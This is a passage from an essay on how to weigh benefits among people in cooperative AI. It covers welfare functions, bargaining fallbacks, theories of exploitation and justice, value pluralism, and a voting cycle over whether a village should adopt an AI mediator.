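Sen also proposed a middle way, in which we compare gains only roughly. Suppose we are confident that a pound matters between one and two times as much to a driver as to the firms. The drivers' loss of £40 is then equivalent to a loss of between £40 and £80 for the firms. Even £80 is less than the firms' gain of £100, so the swap raises the sum. If a pound might matter up to three times as much to a driver, the loss could be equivalent to £120, and we can't say whether the sum rises. Rough comparisons may be precise enough for many practical decisions.

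An example with irrigation water shows how much these assumptions can matter. Suppose Anna and Ben have equal rights to 100 units of water. Each unit is worth 2 pounds to Anna and 1 pound to Ben, and neither earns anything without water.

| Rule | Water for Anna | Water for Ben | Anna gains | Ben gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Best for the worst-off | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
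| Highest product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The rules also differ in whether a farmer can gain by lying. If the planner maximises the sum, Ben can get all the water by claiming a unit is worth 3 pounds to him. Under the worst-off rule, Anna can raise her share from 33.3 to 50 by claiming a unit is worth only 1 pound to her. If the planner maximises the product, the split stays at 50 each whatever they claim. Shilov and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each farmer gets water in proportion to their rights. Many places already divide irrigation water this way, and the product rule gives one justification for doing so. But the rule takes existing rights as given, so a farmer without rights gets no water.

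Shilov and colleagues also consider a road network in which some commuters have already had a long drive when they reach the junction where others join. After the junction, some drivers can take a fast road and the rest must take a slow one. If the planner only minimises total delay, it doesn't matter who gets the fast road. If the planner also gives weight to the longest delay, the long-distance commuters should get some compensation. A navigation app that minimises average travel time gives no weight to the longest delay, whether or not its designers thought about it.

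### What research scores leave out

Researchers usually judge AI systems by a single number, so they too have to choose how to combine benefits. Rosenfeld and Xu argue that even accuracy, the share of predictions a system gets right, amounts to a welfare function in which everyone has equal weight and gains the same from a correct prediction. They imagine a school that selects students for extra help by predicting who would pass an exam if they received it. Maximising accuracy takes no account of how much passing would matter to each student.

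When evaluating cooperative AI, it matters whose results count toward the score. Melting Pot, a widely used collection of test games from DeepMind, places the agents under test among background agents that researchers trained beforehand. The score counts only the average return of the agents under test, so they can raise it by cooperating with the background agents or by taking advantage of them. This is a reasonable measure of how well an agent copes with strangers, but it corresponds to what Dafoe and colleagues call the individual perspective, and a high score is not evidence that everyone in the game did well.

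Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) score outcomes in *GT-HARMBENCH* by adding both players' payoffs. They turned entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one scenario, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. They tested 15 language models from 2024 and 2025. When each model played against itself, it reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases on average.

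Cobben and colleagues compared the sum with the worst-off rule and the Nash product. All three gave the same best outcomes in 90 per cent of the scenarios, so the main results use only the sum. Every disagreement came from Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The sum is 6 whether one or both swerve, so both outcomes count as best. Under the worst-off rule, it is better for both to swerve, because the lower payoff is then 3 rather than 1. The Nash product gives the same result if gains are measured from the crash, since 13 × 13 = 169 when both swerve and 11 × 15 = 165 when only one does.

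There were 379 Chicken scenarios, so the rules must have conflicted in roughly two fifths of them. In those cases, a model that bullies its opponent into giving way can contribute to a perfect score under the sum rule but fail under the others.

The high rate of agreement also reflects the choice of games. Cobben and colleagues used only symmetric games, in which the players have interchangeable positions, to study cooperation separately from differences in power or information. Only 12 of the 144 basic two-player games are symmetric, and these leave little room for fair rules to conflict. The digger problem is not symmetric, so the benchmark has no scenario like it. A model could do very well on all 1,535 scenarios and still have no way to choose between an efficient outcome and an equal one.

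*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports a case in which the choice of measure makes a large difference. In its version of the game Clean Up, five agents share an orchard beside a river. An agent gets one point for each apple it eats. Apples stop growing if the river fills with waste, but agents earn no points for cleaning it.

Mohamed and colleagues compared many ways of making agents care about each other. In some, the agents could see each other's rewards, while in others they had to estimate those rewards from each other's actions. The researchers selected one set-up by total harvest and one by Nash welfare, which here is a geometric mean with a small adjustment for zeros. They then trained each again in eight new runs.

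| Selected by | Total apples | Average per agent | Poorest agent | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harvest | 1,405 | 281 | 5 | 65 |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 271 | 252 | 270 |

The harvests differ by less than 4 per cent, well within the uncertainty of the estimates, but a researcher who reported only the total would have chosen the set-up with the larger harvest. In that set-up, the two poorest agents did 86 per cent of the cleaning, and one agent ended up with almost no apples. In the other, the two poorest did about half the cleaning, and all five agents ate about the same amount. The agents in this second set-up could not see each other's rewards, but they disliked inequality and took account of what each agent was likely to earn next, so they did not treat a cleaner as falling behind.

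Nash welfare is not always the better measure of cooperation. Mohamed and colleagues also tested seven agents in Commons Harvest, a game in which apples grow back only if the agents leave some uneaten. Agents with no concern for the others had the highest Nash welfare, 42. They collected 302 points in total, and the poorest had 31. The group with the largest total collected 744, but its poorest agent had only 3 and its Nash welfare was about 27. These agents left apples to regrow and collected more than twice as much as the selfish group, but most of them may still have been better off in the selfish group.

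A split can be equal in apples but unequal in benefit. In another test of Clean Up, two of the five agents valued each apple at 2 instead of 1. They ate about as many apples as the others under every learning method, so they got about twice the benefit. Giving them more of the apples would raise the total benefit but widen this gap.

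## Who has to be counted, and compared with what?

The flooding of Carol's garden showed that changing who is counted can change the verdict even if the welfare function stays the same. The same can happen when Anna and Ben hire a digger. The early week gives Anna 4 and Ben 1, and the late week gives them 2 each. Suppose the digger has to cross Carol's lawn to reach the ditch. In the early week the ground is still soft, so she loses 2 from the damage. By the late week the ground is firm and she loses nothing. The digger's driver has other work in the late week but not in the early one, so the early job is worth 2 to him.

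| People counted | Early week | Late week | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Early |
| Anna, Ben and Carol | 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | Late |
| Anna, Ben, Carol and the driver | 4 + 1 − 2 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 4 | Early |

Counting Carol also makes Anna's rule and Ben's agree. The late week now has the higher sum, and it is still better for the worst-off person, who gets 0 instead of −2. Counting the driver as well makes the rules conflict again.

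Stastny and colleagues treat it as uncontroversial that a welfare function should be impartial, meaning that its score stays the same if the players swap places. But their game has only two players, so a rule can meet this condition and ignore Carol.

Leaving someone out changes the ranking only if their stake is larger than the gap between the options. If we count only Anna and Ben, the early week leads by 1, so counting Carol reverses the ranking only if she loses more than 1 from it. A hundred neighbours who each lose 0.02 would have the same effect as Carol, and they are much easier to overlook.

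### How a fallback shapes the bargain

We also need a baseline, the point from which we measure gains and losses. Bargaining theory uses each party's fallback. Suppose Anna and Ben can earn 100 together. If Anna's fallback is a, Ben's is b, and Anna's share is x, the Nash rule chooses the x that maximises

(x − a)(100 − x − b)

The answer is x = (100 + a − b) / 2, so each gets their fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

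If both fallbacks are 0, Anna and Ben get 50 each. If Anna could earn 40 alone and Ben nothing, the agreement adds only 60, so Anna gets 40 + 30 = 70 and Ben gets 30. An even split would score lower, because Anna would gain 10 and Ben 50, and 10 × 50 is less than 30 × 30. Both gain equally from the agreement, so Anna stays 40 ahead of Ben.

The rule preserves her lead however she got it. She may be able to earn 40 because she spent years learning a trade, or because her grandfather diverted a spring that used to water Ben's land. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a traveller who has to sell her phone after a burglar empties her hotel room. She would accept $100, and the only buyer she can find would pay up to $200, so the Nash price is $150. With more time, she might have got as much as $1,000.

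Fallbacks also give people a reason to make threats. If Anna can ensure that Ben loses 20 whenever they fail to agree, his fallback drops to −20 and her share rises from 70 to 80. She gains even if she never has to carry out the threat.

### One contract, three baselines

Suppose Anna and Ben earn the 100 by irrigating their fields with a new pump. Anna owns the spring, so she could earn 40 alone and Ben nothing. Under an old contract that is about to end, they earned 45 each with a smaller pump. Their AI agents now agree on 70 for Anna and 30 for Ben. If Anna and Ben had equal access to the spring, each could earn 35 alone.

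| Baseline | Anna | Ben | Anna's change under the new contract | Ben's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (old contract) | 45 | 45 | +25 | −15 |
| No agreement | 40 | 0 | +30 | +30 |
| Fair starting point (equal access) | 35 | 35 | +35 | −5 |

The new contract is a Pareto improvement only when compared with no agreement. If Anna and Ben had bargained from the fair starting point, each would have got 50, which is 20 more than Ben gets under the new contract.

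Bargaining theorists often use "status quo" to mean what happens without an agreement. That outcome is the same as the existing arrangement if the parties can carry on as before, but not if the arrangement is ending anyway. Ben cannot keep his 45, just as he could not go back to trading in person once everyone else used agents.

The status quo is usually the easiest baseline to observe, and people have often made plans around it. But it protects those who benefit from a bad arrangement. If the two sellers stopped fixing prices, they would lose 2,025 a week, so ending their collusion is not a Pareto improvement on the status quo. The no-agreement baseline is better for predicting what people will sign, and correctly predicts that Ben will accept 30, but it favours whoever can most easily walk away. A fair starting point avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what is fair, and Anna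 may not accept that Ben has any claim to the spring.

A test proposed by the economist John Roemer could make this disagreement more precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines a group leaving society and asks whether its members would be better off and everyone else worse off. The result depends on what they take with them. If Ben leaves with only what he owns, he gets 0 instead of 30, so he is not exploited under this version of the test. Feudal serfs who would have done better by keeping their own plots and no longer working for a lord would be. If Ben leaves with an equal share of all property, he gets 35, while Anna drops from 70 to 35. Under this second version, the contract is exploitative, provided that Anna also dominates Ben, a condition that Roemer admits he has not made clear. A third version also shares out the benefits of skills and talents.

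### Can a deal that helps both sides wrong one of them?

Exploiting someone, in the sense philosophers mean here, is taking unfair advantage of them, and the victim can still gain from it. If a hiker lost in the desert pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that saves her life, both she and the seller are better off than if they had never met.

It is surprisingly hard to explain why the price is unfair. An unequal split of the gains does not explain it, because if the hiker values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9 per cent of the gains, and by that standard she would be exploiting the seller.

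The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed comparing the price with what the water would cost in a competitive market where nobody could take advantage of special pressure or missing information. This gives the right answer for the hiker, but critics doubt that it works in general. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, explains that Wertheimer's standard leaves out how well off the parties are apart from the deal, and that the philosopher Ruth Sample considers it conservative. Where many people are desperate for work, even a competitive market may pay them very little. Pressure is also not always unfair, since someone who forgets her lunch may reasonably have to pay more for a sandwich than she would like.

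Sample and Jeremy Snyder focus on basic needs instead. In their view, someone who profits from a person whose basic needs are unmet should make sure the deal meets those needs. But two very poor people can trade fairly even if neither can meet the other's needs, and one rich person can cheat another over a yacht.

Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so for him it would matter whether Anna's grandfather stole the spring. Matt Zwolinski objects that it would be wrong to demand everything a stranded traveller owns in return for a rescue, even if poor planning caused the trouble. He adds that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone.

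Some philosophers doubt that such deals can be seriously wrong. According to the "nonworseness claim", dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than refusing to deal, as long as there is a right to refuse, both sides consent and benefit, and nobody else is harmed. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* points out that Wertheimer, who discussed the claim, rejects it. The claim does have some force. After a hurricane, a trader who drives to the affected area and sells generators at a very high price helps the buyers more than a trader who stays at home, so it seems odd to blame only the first. We could accept the claim and still blame the first trader, but then we would have to blame the second at least as much.

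One reply is that people can be free to refuse a deal and still have a duty to deal fairly if they make one. Nobody has to open a shop, but a shopkeeper who charges customers of one race double wrongs them, even if they would rather pay double than have no shop. This reply seems right, and it shows that a deal can wrong someone without making anyone worse off than they would be with no deal. We shouldn't necessarily ban such a deal, because a ban might leave the weaker party with nothing.

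Suppose a law guarantees Ben a minimum share of the 100. If the minimum is 50, Anna still gets 50, which is more than the 40 she could earn alone, so she signs. If it is 65, she would get only 35, so she refuses and Ben gets nothing. A minimum of up to 60 can help Ben, but whoever sets it needs a good estimate of Anna's fallback. Improving Ben's own fallback could also help him. If he could earn 20 without Anna, the Nash rule would give him 40 instead of 30, and he would still have 20 if she walked away.

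Anna may not know how weak Ben's position was, because her agent did the negotiating. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson has argued that exploiters must gain unfairly and believe, or have reason to believe, that their gain wrongs the other person. On this account, Anna may not have exploited Ben. In a later work, *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Ferguson disputes the common view that unfairness is what makes exploitation wrong. Whether or not Anna is to blame, Ben gets 20 less than he would have from a fair starting point, and an assessment of who benefits should include that.

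### Justice among people who can contribute

Ben at least has something Anna needs. According to some theories, people have claims of justice only if they can take part in cooperation that benefits everyone involved. Buchanan (1993), in *The Morality of Inclusion*, calls this view "justice as self-interested reciprocity" and considers David Gauthier its most systematic defender. In Gauthier's theory, rights come from an agreement that rational, self-interested people would make.

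An older version is based on the ability to do harm. Epicurus wrote that nothing is just or unjust towards creatures that could not make a contract not to harm each other. David Hume suggested that creatures like us but powerless to harm us could hope for mercy but could not expect justice. Such theories are attractive because they are meant to give even selfish people a reason to be just, without requiring them to accept any moral judgements first.

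Gauthier makes one exception. People have a right not to be made worse off by others' actions, even before any agreement. This would protect Carol's garden. But suppose another neighbour, Dan, has a field on the same ditch. He cannot dig because his back is permanently bad, and he cannot afford to pay someone else to. If Anna and Ben leave his part of the ditch silted, they do not make him worse off, so Gauthier's exception gives him no claim on them.

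Buchanan calls the exception ad hoc because it softens the theory with an ordinary moral judgement, although the theory was supposed to accept only principles grounded in self-interest. Without the exception, Carol is protected only if she can offer or threaten something. But if Gauthier keeps it, he needs to explain why he allows this moral judgement and not another, such as that Dan deserves some help.

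Defenders can reply that self-interest supports more help than it seems to. Anna and Ben may owe something to people they expect to cooperate with later, so they might help Dan if his back were likely to heal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) reports, Lawrence Becker argues that even selfish bargainers would support generous health provision, because they and the people they love are likely to need it. This is a good argument for insuring against injuries that anyone might suffer, but it is weaker when people know that they and their families will never be in the excluded group.

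John Rawls also thought of society as cooperation for mutual advantage, but he measured the advantage from a fair baseline. In his theory, people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, as in Harsanyi's argument. Someone who might turn out to be either Anna or Ben cannot use Anna's spring to bargain for better terms. Rawls argued that people in this position would allow social and economic inequalities only if they worked to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. As Buchanan explains, Rawls did not require the principles to appeal to people who profit from an unjust society.

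However, Rawls assumed that everyone covered by the choice would be a "fully cooperating" member of society throughout their adult life. He put off considering people with severe and permanent disabilities until a later stage, when the society makes its laws. The people choosing the principles therefore know that they will not have such a disability, so they have no selfish reason to give anything up to include people who do, and some reason not to.

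Philosophers have tried to repair this part of the theory. Cynthia Stark would include people with disabilities when the society writes its constitution, before it makes ordinary laws. Henry Richardson would drop the assumption of full cooperation. Martha Nussbaum accepts that Richardson's change would largely solve the exclusion problem, but argues that it removes much of what made the theory a contract. A contract between parties with roughly equal powers, who each give something in return, is hard to extend to someone who may never be able to give anything.

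*Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* keeps some reciprocity. It argues that our duties to share fairly do not depend on what others have already given us, although we need reasonable assurance that those who can reciprocate will. Anna could then refuse to work for Ben if he stayed at home out of laziness, but she could not refuse to work for Dan for the same reason.

Buchanan contrasts reciprocity with "subject-centred" theories, which base people's claims on what they are like, such as their capacity to reason or to be happy, rather than on what they can do for others. These theories include Dan more easily, though perhaps not as securely as we might want. Buchanan notes that a utilitarian might deny rights to some severely disabled people if recognising those rights did not maximise total utility.

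### The choice of who can contribute

Whether someone can contribute also depends on how other people have organised their cooperation. Arneson, in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?*, restates an argument about this from *From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler. It starts from Wikler's observation that people count as able or disabled depending on how well their traits fit the prevailing forms of cooperation. People created those forms and can change them. A society usually has one dominant scheme, which includes the entry requirements for jobs, schools and government. Choosing that scheme means choosing who can take part and who may be left out, so justice should limit which schemes a society may choose.

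Suppose Anna, Ben and an older neighbour, Edith, sell food to each other by telephone. They could switch to having AI agents do all the trading, but Edith cannot use an agent. They could also use agents and pay to keep a telephone line open for her.

| Scheme | Anna | Ben | Edith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone only | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
| AI agents only | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| AI agents and a telephone line | 38 | 38 | 20 | 96 |

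If they trade by telephone, Edith is a contributor and can expect a fair share. If they trade only through agents, she contributes nothing, although she has the same eggs to sell. We cannot use a theory that gives claims only to contributors to judge whether excluding her was just, because we have to choose a scheme before we know who the contributors are. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan making this objection.

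If a defender of reciprocity let all three neighbours bargain over the scheme itself, Edith would have nothing to bargain with, because Anna and Ben can get 50 each without her. Schmidtz puts reciprocity at the core of a just society but denies that any single principle is the whole of justice. His position therefore allows us to use a different principle to choose the scheme and reciprocity to divide the work within it.

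Anna and Ben also have a reasonable interest in a more productive scheme. Compared with trading by telephone, using agents while keeping a telephone line makes both of them better off and leaves Edith as well off as before. Compared with using only agents, keeping the line costs Anna and Ben a total of £24 and gives Edith £20. Arneson says the book leaves this conflict unresolved. He himself gives extra weight to benefits for people whose lives would otherwise go badly. If a pound for Edith counts at least 1.2 times as much as a pound for the others, keeping the line is worth it.

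The cost of including people often depends on when we do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ramps and lifts are fairly cheap in a new building but difficult and expensive to add to a nineteenth-century one. The same may be true of systems in which AI agents trade. Including everyone in everything is probably impossible, and not every disadvantage a scheme causes is unjust. But designers have the most freedom before a scheme becomes dominant.

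### How far "all" extends

Future people cannot offer us anything in return or threaten us, so a theory based on mutual advantage protects them mainly through people alive today who care about them. Gauthier's exception could help, but it needs a baseline, and we often cannot say how well off a particular future person would otherwise have been, because who is born depends partly on what we do now. Adding up everyone's welfare avoids this problem as long as the number of people stays the same. If the number changes, we also have to decide whether a larger population is better.

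Epicurus's view excludes animals from justice because they cannot make contracts. A theory based on the capacity to suffer would include many of them, because they can suffer. Under that theory, if frogs live in the silted ditch, Anna and Ben would have to consider them before clearing it, even if no neighbour minded.

AI systems could present the opposite case. An agent that negotiates well and keeps its promises meets much of the standard for being counted under a theory based on mutual advantage, even if it has no experiences. A theory based on suffering would exclude that agent but include a system that could suffer, even if it had nothing to offer. If such systems ever exist, a developer might run a million copies of one. If each copy counted as much as a person, the copies would dominate almost any sum.

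The Cooperative AI Foundation does not settle these cases on its mission page. Its definition of cooperative intelligence covers "humans, machines, or organisations", so machines can be among those cooperating, but the foundation does not say there whether their welfare would count. It looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, without saying how much weight people born after that should have.

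The foundation names a baseline for its own work, prioritising improvements that would have been unlikely without its support, but none for the people its research affects. A project that led to Anna and Ben's new contract could therefore correctly report either that Ben had gained 30 or that he had lost 15, depending on the baseline it used.

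## What if people disagree about what counts as a benefit?

Anna, Ben and Carol live in a village of 23 households that settles its disputes in an open meeting. Anyone may speak, and the meeting continues until nobody objects to the outcome, which usually takes six evenings. A company offers the village an AI mediator. Each side privately tells the mediator what it would accept, and if the two positions overlap, the mediator proposes a settlement the same evening.

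The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) describes mediation of this kind as one way AI might help people cooperate. Negotiators who fear looking weak to their own side could tell an AI system which compromises they would accept. If it found no agreement, it would erase what they had said.

Suppose the villagers agree on all the facts, including that both methods produce settlements that last equally well. Anna prefers the mediator because it saves her five evenings. Carol prefers the meeting because she thinks neighbours owe each other their reasons, and because the others first heard at a meeting what the flooding had done to her garden. The mediator might have got her the same compensation without anyone having to listen to her.

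More information would not settle this disagreement. Anna and Carol also cannot each use the method they prefer, because a dispute between them has to go to either the mediator or the meeting. If enough households switch to the mediator, the meeting may stop being held. Carol would then lose something she values, even if the mediator treated her well every time.

### Values without a common measure

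The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, which may conflict and may have no common measure. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that we cannot fully achieve all good things together, so choosing more of one can mean a real loss of another. A pluralist is not a relativist, and can still hold that settling disputes by threats is worse than either the meeting or the mediator.

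Suppose a consultant tries to settle the disagreement by scoring each method from 0 to 10. The meeting gets 2 for speed and 9 for participation, and the mediator gets 9 and 4. If speed has weight w and participation has weight 1 − w, the meeting's total is 9 − 7w and the mediator's is 4 + 5w. The mediator scores higher if w is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. With equal weights, the consultant will report 6.5 for the mediator and 5.5 for the meeting. The consultant's choice of weights determines this ranking, even though the totals look like measurements.

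Publishing the weight would help, but it may not be enough. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described a test for incommensurable options. Suppose Ben has thought carefully and cannot say that either method is better. The company then makes the mediator ten minutes faster. If the two methods had been equal, the mediator would now be better. If Ben still cannot say that it is, they were not equal. A single score cannot express this, because it either ranks one option above the other or ties them, and any improvement breaks a tie.

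The consultant could instead use a range of weights. If every weight on speed between 0.3 and 0.5 is reasonable, and the meeting scores higher at one end of that range and the mediator at the other, then neither is better overall. Making the mediator slightly faster doesn't change that. Sen uses a similar method to make rough comparisons between people, but here the comparison is between values.

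Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that such options can still be compared. Her argument would start with a terrible meeting in which one family shouts everyone else down, which is clearly worse than the mediator. That meeting could be improved in tiny steps until it was as good as the village's real one. Chang thinks it implausible that one tiny step could turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. She concludes that the mediator and the real meeting are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome has suggested that these cases are merely vague, as it can be vague whether someone is bald.

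The fact that we make such choices all the time doesn't show that we have a common measure, because a choice can create a trade-off that did not exist before. If the village keeps its meeting, we can work out afterwards which weights fit that decision, but those weights may not have existed beforehand, and a neighbouring village wouldn't necessarily be wrong to choose the mediator. A benchmark that scored both villages by speed of agreement would give one of them a failing score.

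*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on Berlin and others to argue that real conflicts of value should be visible when people deliberate, and that the conditions of deliberation matter as much as the result. The private mediator does badly by this standard because it hides the conflict even when it resolves the dispute. But some people will compromise only in private, so making every conflict visible would prevent some compromises.

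### Principles that people can accept for different reasons

One response is to look for fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, concludes that this is the main task. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone else of it. Building it into powerful AI systems would therefore impose it on people who disagreed, and could lead to domination.

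Gabriel considers three ways to find these principles. People may already agree on some principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Human rights are his main example. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they promote welfare. Alternatively, we could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which hides their moral beliefs as well as who they will be. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, and might insist that it work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Finally, people could discuss and vote on principles, which would also show that they had actually endorsed them.

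Gabriel recognises that broad principles may provide little guidance. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but rule out only some actions, while rights to goods such as health care provide more guidance but have less support. The villagers might all agree that nobody should be forced to accept a settlement, but both the meeting and the mediator meet that condition, so it does not help them choose between the two.

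Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues, who reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. The largest share of these guidelines came from private industry, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented.

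Razeghi (2026) turns this into a broader objection in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. He argues that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, so somebody has to interpret them and decide which takes priority. He cites findings that in a substantial share of the data used to train AI systems on human preferences, the principles either conflict or favour neither response.

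Developers often leave these decisions to annotators, who are paid to judge which of two responses is better. Suppose the mediator's developer asks for responses that are honest and reassuring, and Carol asks whether her garden will flood again. One annotator may prefer a blunt "probably", while another prefers a gentler answer that leaves the risk unclear. Each has decided whether honesty or reassurance matters more, although the developer never asked them to. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false appearance of ethical compliance.

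In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) respond to concerns of this kind by focusing on the process that produces principles for AI, rather than on the principles themselves. They argue that telling AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance and fails to justify its behaviour to the people it affects. Instead, AI should follow principles that come from fair processes, which they think could produce a complete set that takes account of context.

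This is a good reply if the process can continue. If a village committee wrote "be honest and reassuring" and then disbanded, the annotators would still not know which principle comes first. A standing committee could consider Carol's question and decide. But that takes time, and the villagers may also disagree about who should sit on the committee and how it should vote. Gabriel himself mentions the risk of a regress, in which each fair procedure needs another to justify it.

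Existing methods of training AI may be a long way from this ideal. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and giving a model a written constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of these three methods gives us good enough grounds to think the model's answers are correct, or makes those answers politically legitimate.

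### Living together without agreeing

Perhaps the village needs ways to keep its disagreements from escalating more than it needs shared principles. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) defend a view of this kind in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They think it is more useful to treat disagreement as permanent and ask "How can we live together?"

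The quilt is the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of moral progress. Each community is a patch with its own norms, and courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise hold the patches together. Rival parties can pass laws together without sharing values, as long as they follow the legislature's rules. Similarly, Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to act appropriately in each setting. They propose giving the systems more information about their setting, letting communities shape the ones they use, updating them through feedback, and dividing authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

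Under this approach, our village could keep its meeting while the next one adopted the mediator. This allows for the possibility that both have chosen reasonably. It is less helpful when a dispute crosses the boundary, for example if the ditch runs through both villages. They then need a common procedure, and each will probably prefer its own. Leibo and colleagues accept that communities often make claims on outsiders, as when environmental groups seek laws that bind everyone, and they rely on institutions to manage them.

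A community may treat some of its own members badly. Suppose a village lets only landowners speak at its meetings. An AI system that learned to act appropriately there would learn to ignore tenants. Gabriel argued in 2020 that we may need to put limits on technology when a society's practices are oppressive, even if they have wide support.

Leibo and colleagues answer that their view is pragmatism rather than relativism. It allows for widely held procedural norms and for condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, but they regard these norms as products of history that should be defended on practical grounds. They also suggest that the company that develops a general model could maintain basic safety limits while others adapt the model to their communities.

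This reply only partly answers the worry. Silencing tenants is not a war crime, and it may be very stable. Leibo and colleagues themselves write that social arrangements can last because people accept them as legitimate, because the powerful benefit from them, because the state enforces them, or through inertia. So the absence of open conflict is weak evidence that everyone benefits. Requiring that every affected person have a voice could protect the tenants, but it would bring us back to something like Gabriel's search for shared principles. The two views seem to differ mostly over how much people must agree on and whether to expect more agreement with time.

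Leibo and colleagues treat that last point as an empirical question, and they cite research suggesting that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. The research is a reason to doubt that people will agree soon, but it can't show what they would believe under ideal conditions, which nobody has observed.

### Standards for a particular role

The villagers could also ask what a good mediator should do, instead of which outcomes are best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this approach in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about these but should not be the target of alignment. In their view, AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people concerned have negotiated and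 agreed on.

Ben might think the mediator is excellent at its job and still want the village to keep its meeting. His rating reflects only how well it mediates, while his wish to keep the meeting reflects everything that matters to him. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* treats these as different kinds of preference that an AI system should learn to tell apart. A developer who counted Ben's high rating as a vote for the mediator would misread him.

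Anna and Carol disagree about the value of time and of being heard, but they might agree that the mediator should favour neither side, keep secrets, never invent an offer, and send a dispute to the meeting if either party asks. The last rule protects much of what Carol cares about without requiring Anna to value it. Almost no one could have arrived at such a rule by adding up how much each household likes the mediator.

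The standards for some roles, however, have historically been unfair. If a nineteenth-century household had negotiated standards for a servant, the result would have reflected how hard it was for the servant to refuse. The same problem arises with an AI system that screens tenants or manages workers if landlords and employers write most of its standards. In bargaining over norms, as in bargaining over money, the outcome depends on what each party can fall back on if they don't agree.

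Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that they want a contractualist understanding of living with AI. Contractualists ask which standards people could justify to each other, which is a stricter test than asking what they would sign. Even if a servant signed, I would still need to explain to them why the terms were fair, and that requires some idea of fairness that does not come from the servant's role.

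Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, adds that fixed documents such as constitutions are not enough because norms keep changing. She wants AI systems to understand and follow the shared judgements by which a society organises itself, and to adapt as those judgements change. A mediator that did this would keep its standards up to date, but it would also follow the village if the village's norms got worse. The agents in Chen's experiments adapted in this way when they copied their group's favouritism.

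### What Arrow's theorem rules out

If the villagers still disagree, they may have to vote. Suppose the options are to keep the meeting, use the mediator, or try a mixed system in which the mediator drafts a proposal and the meeting decides. The 23 households rank them as follows.

| Households | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Meeting | Mediator | Mixed |
| 4 | Meeting | Mixed | Mediator |
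| 9 | Mediator | Mixed | Meeting |
| 4 | Mixed | Meeting | Mediator |
| 2 | Mixed | Mediator | Meeting |

These rankings follow the pattern of an example in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). The households prefer the meeting to the mediator by 12 to 11, the mediator to the mixed system by 13 to 10, and the mixed system to the meeting by 15 to 8. The majority preferences form a cycle, although no household's own ranking does.

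Three well-known voting rules then give three different winners. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Instant run-off removes the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes. In this case, ranked pairs ignores the narrowest of the three majorities.

| Rule | Collective ranking | What happens if one losing option is withdrawn |
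|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Mixed, mediator, meeting | Without the meeting, the mediator beats the mixed system 13 to 10 |
| Instant run-off | Meeting, mediator, mixed | Without the mediator, the mixed system beats the meeting 15 to 8 |
| Ranked pairs | Mediator, mixed, meeting | Without the mixed system, the meeting beats the mediator 12 to 11 |

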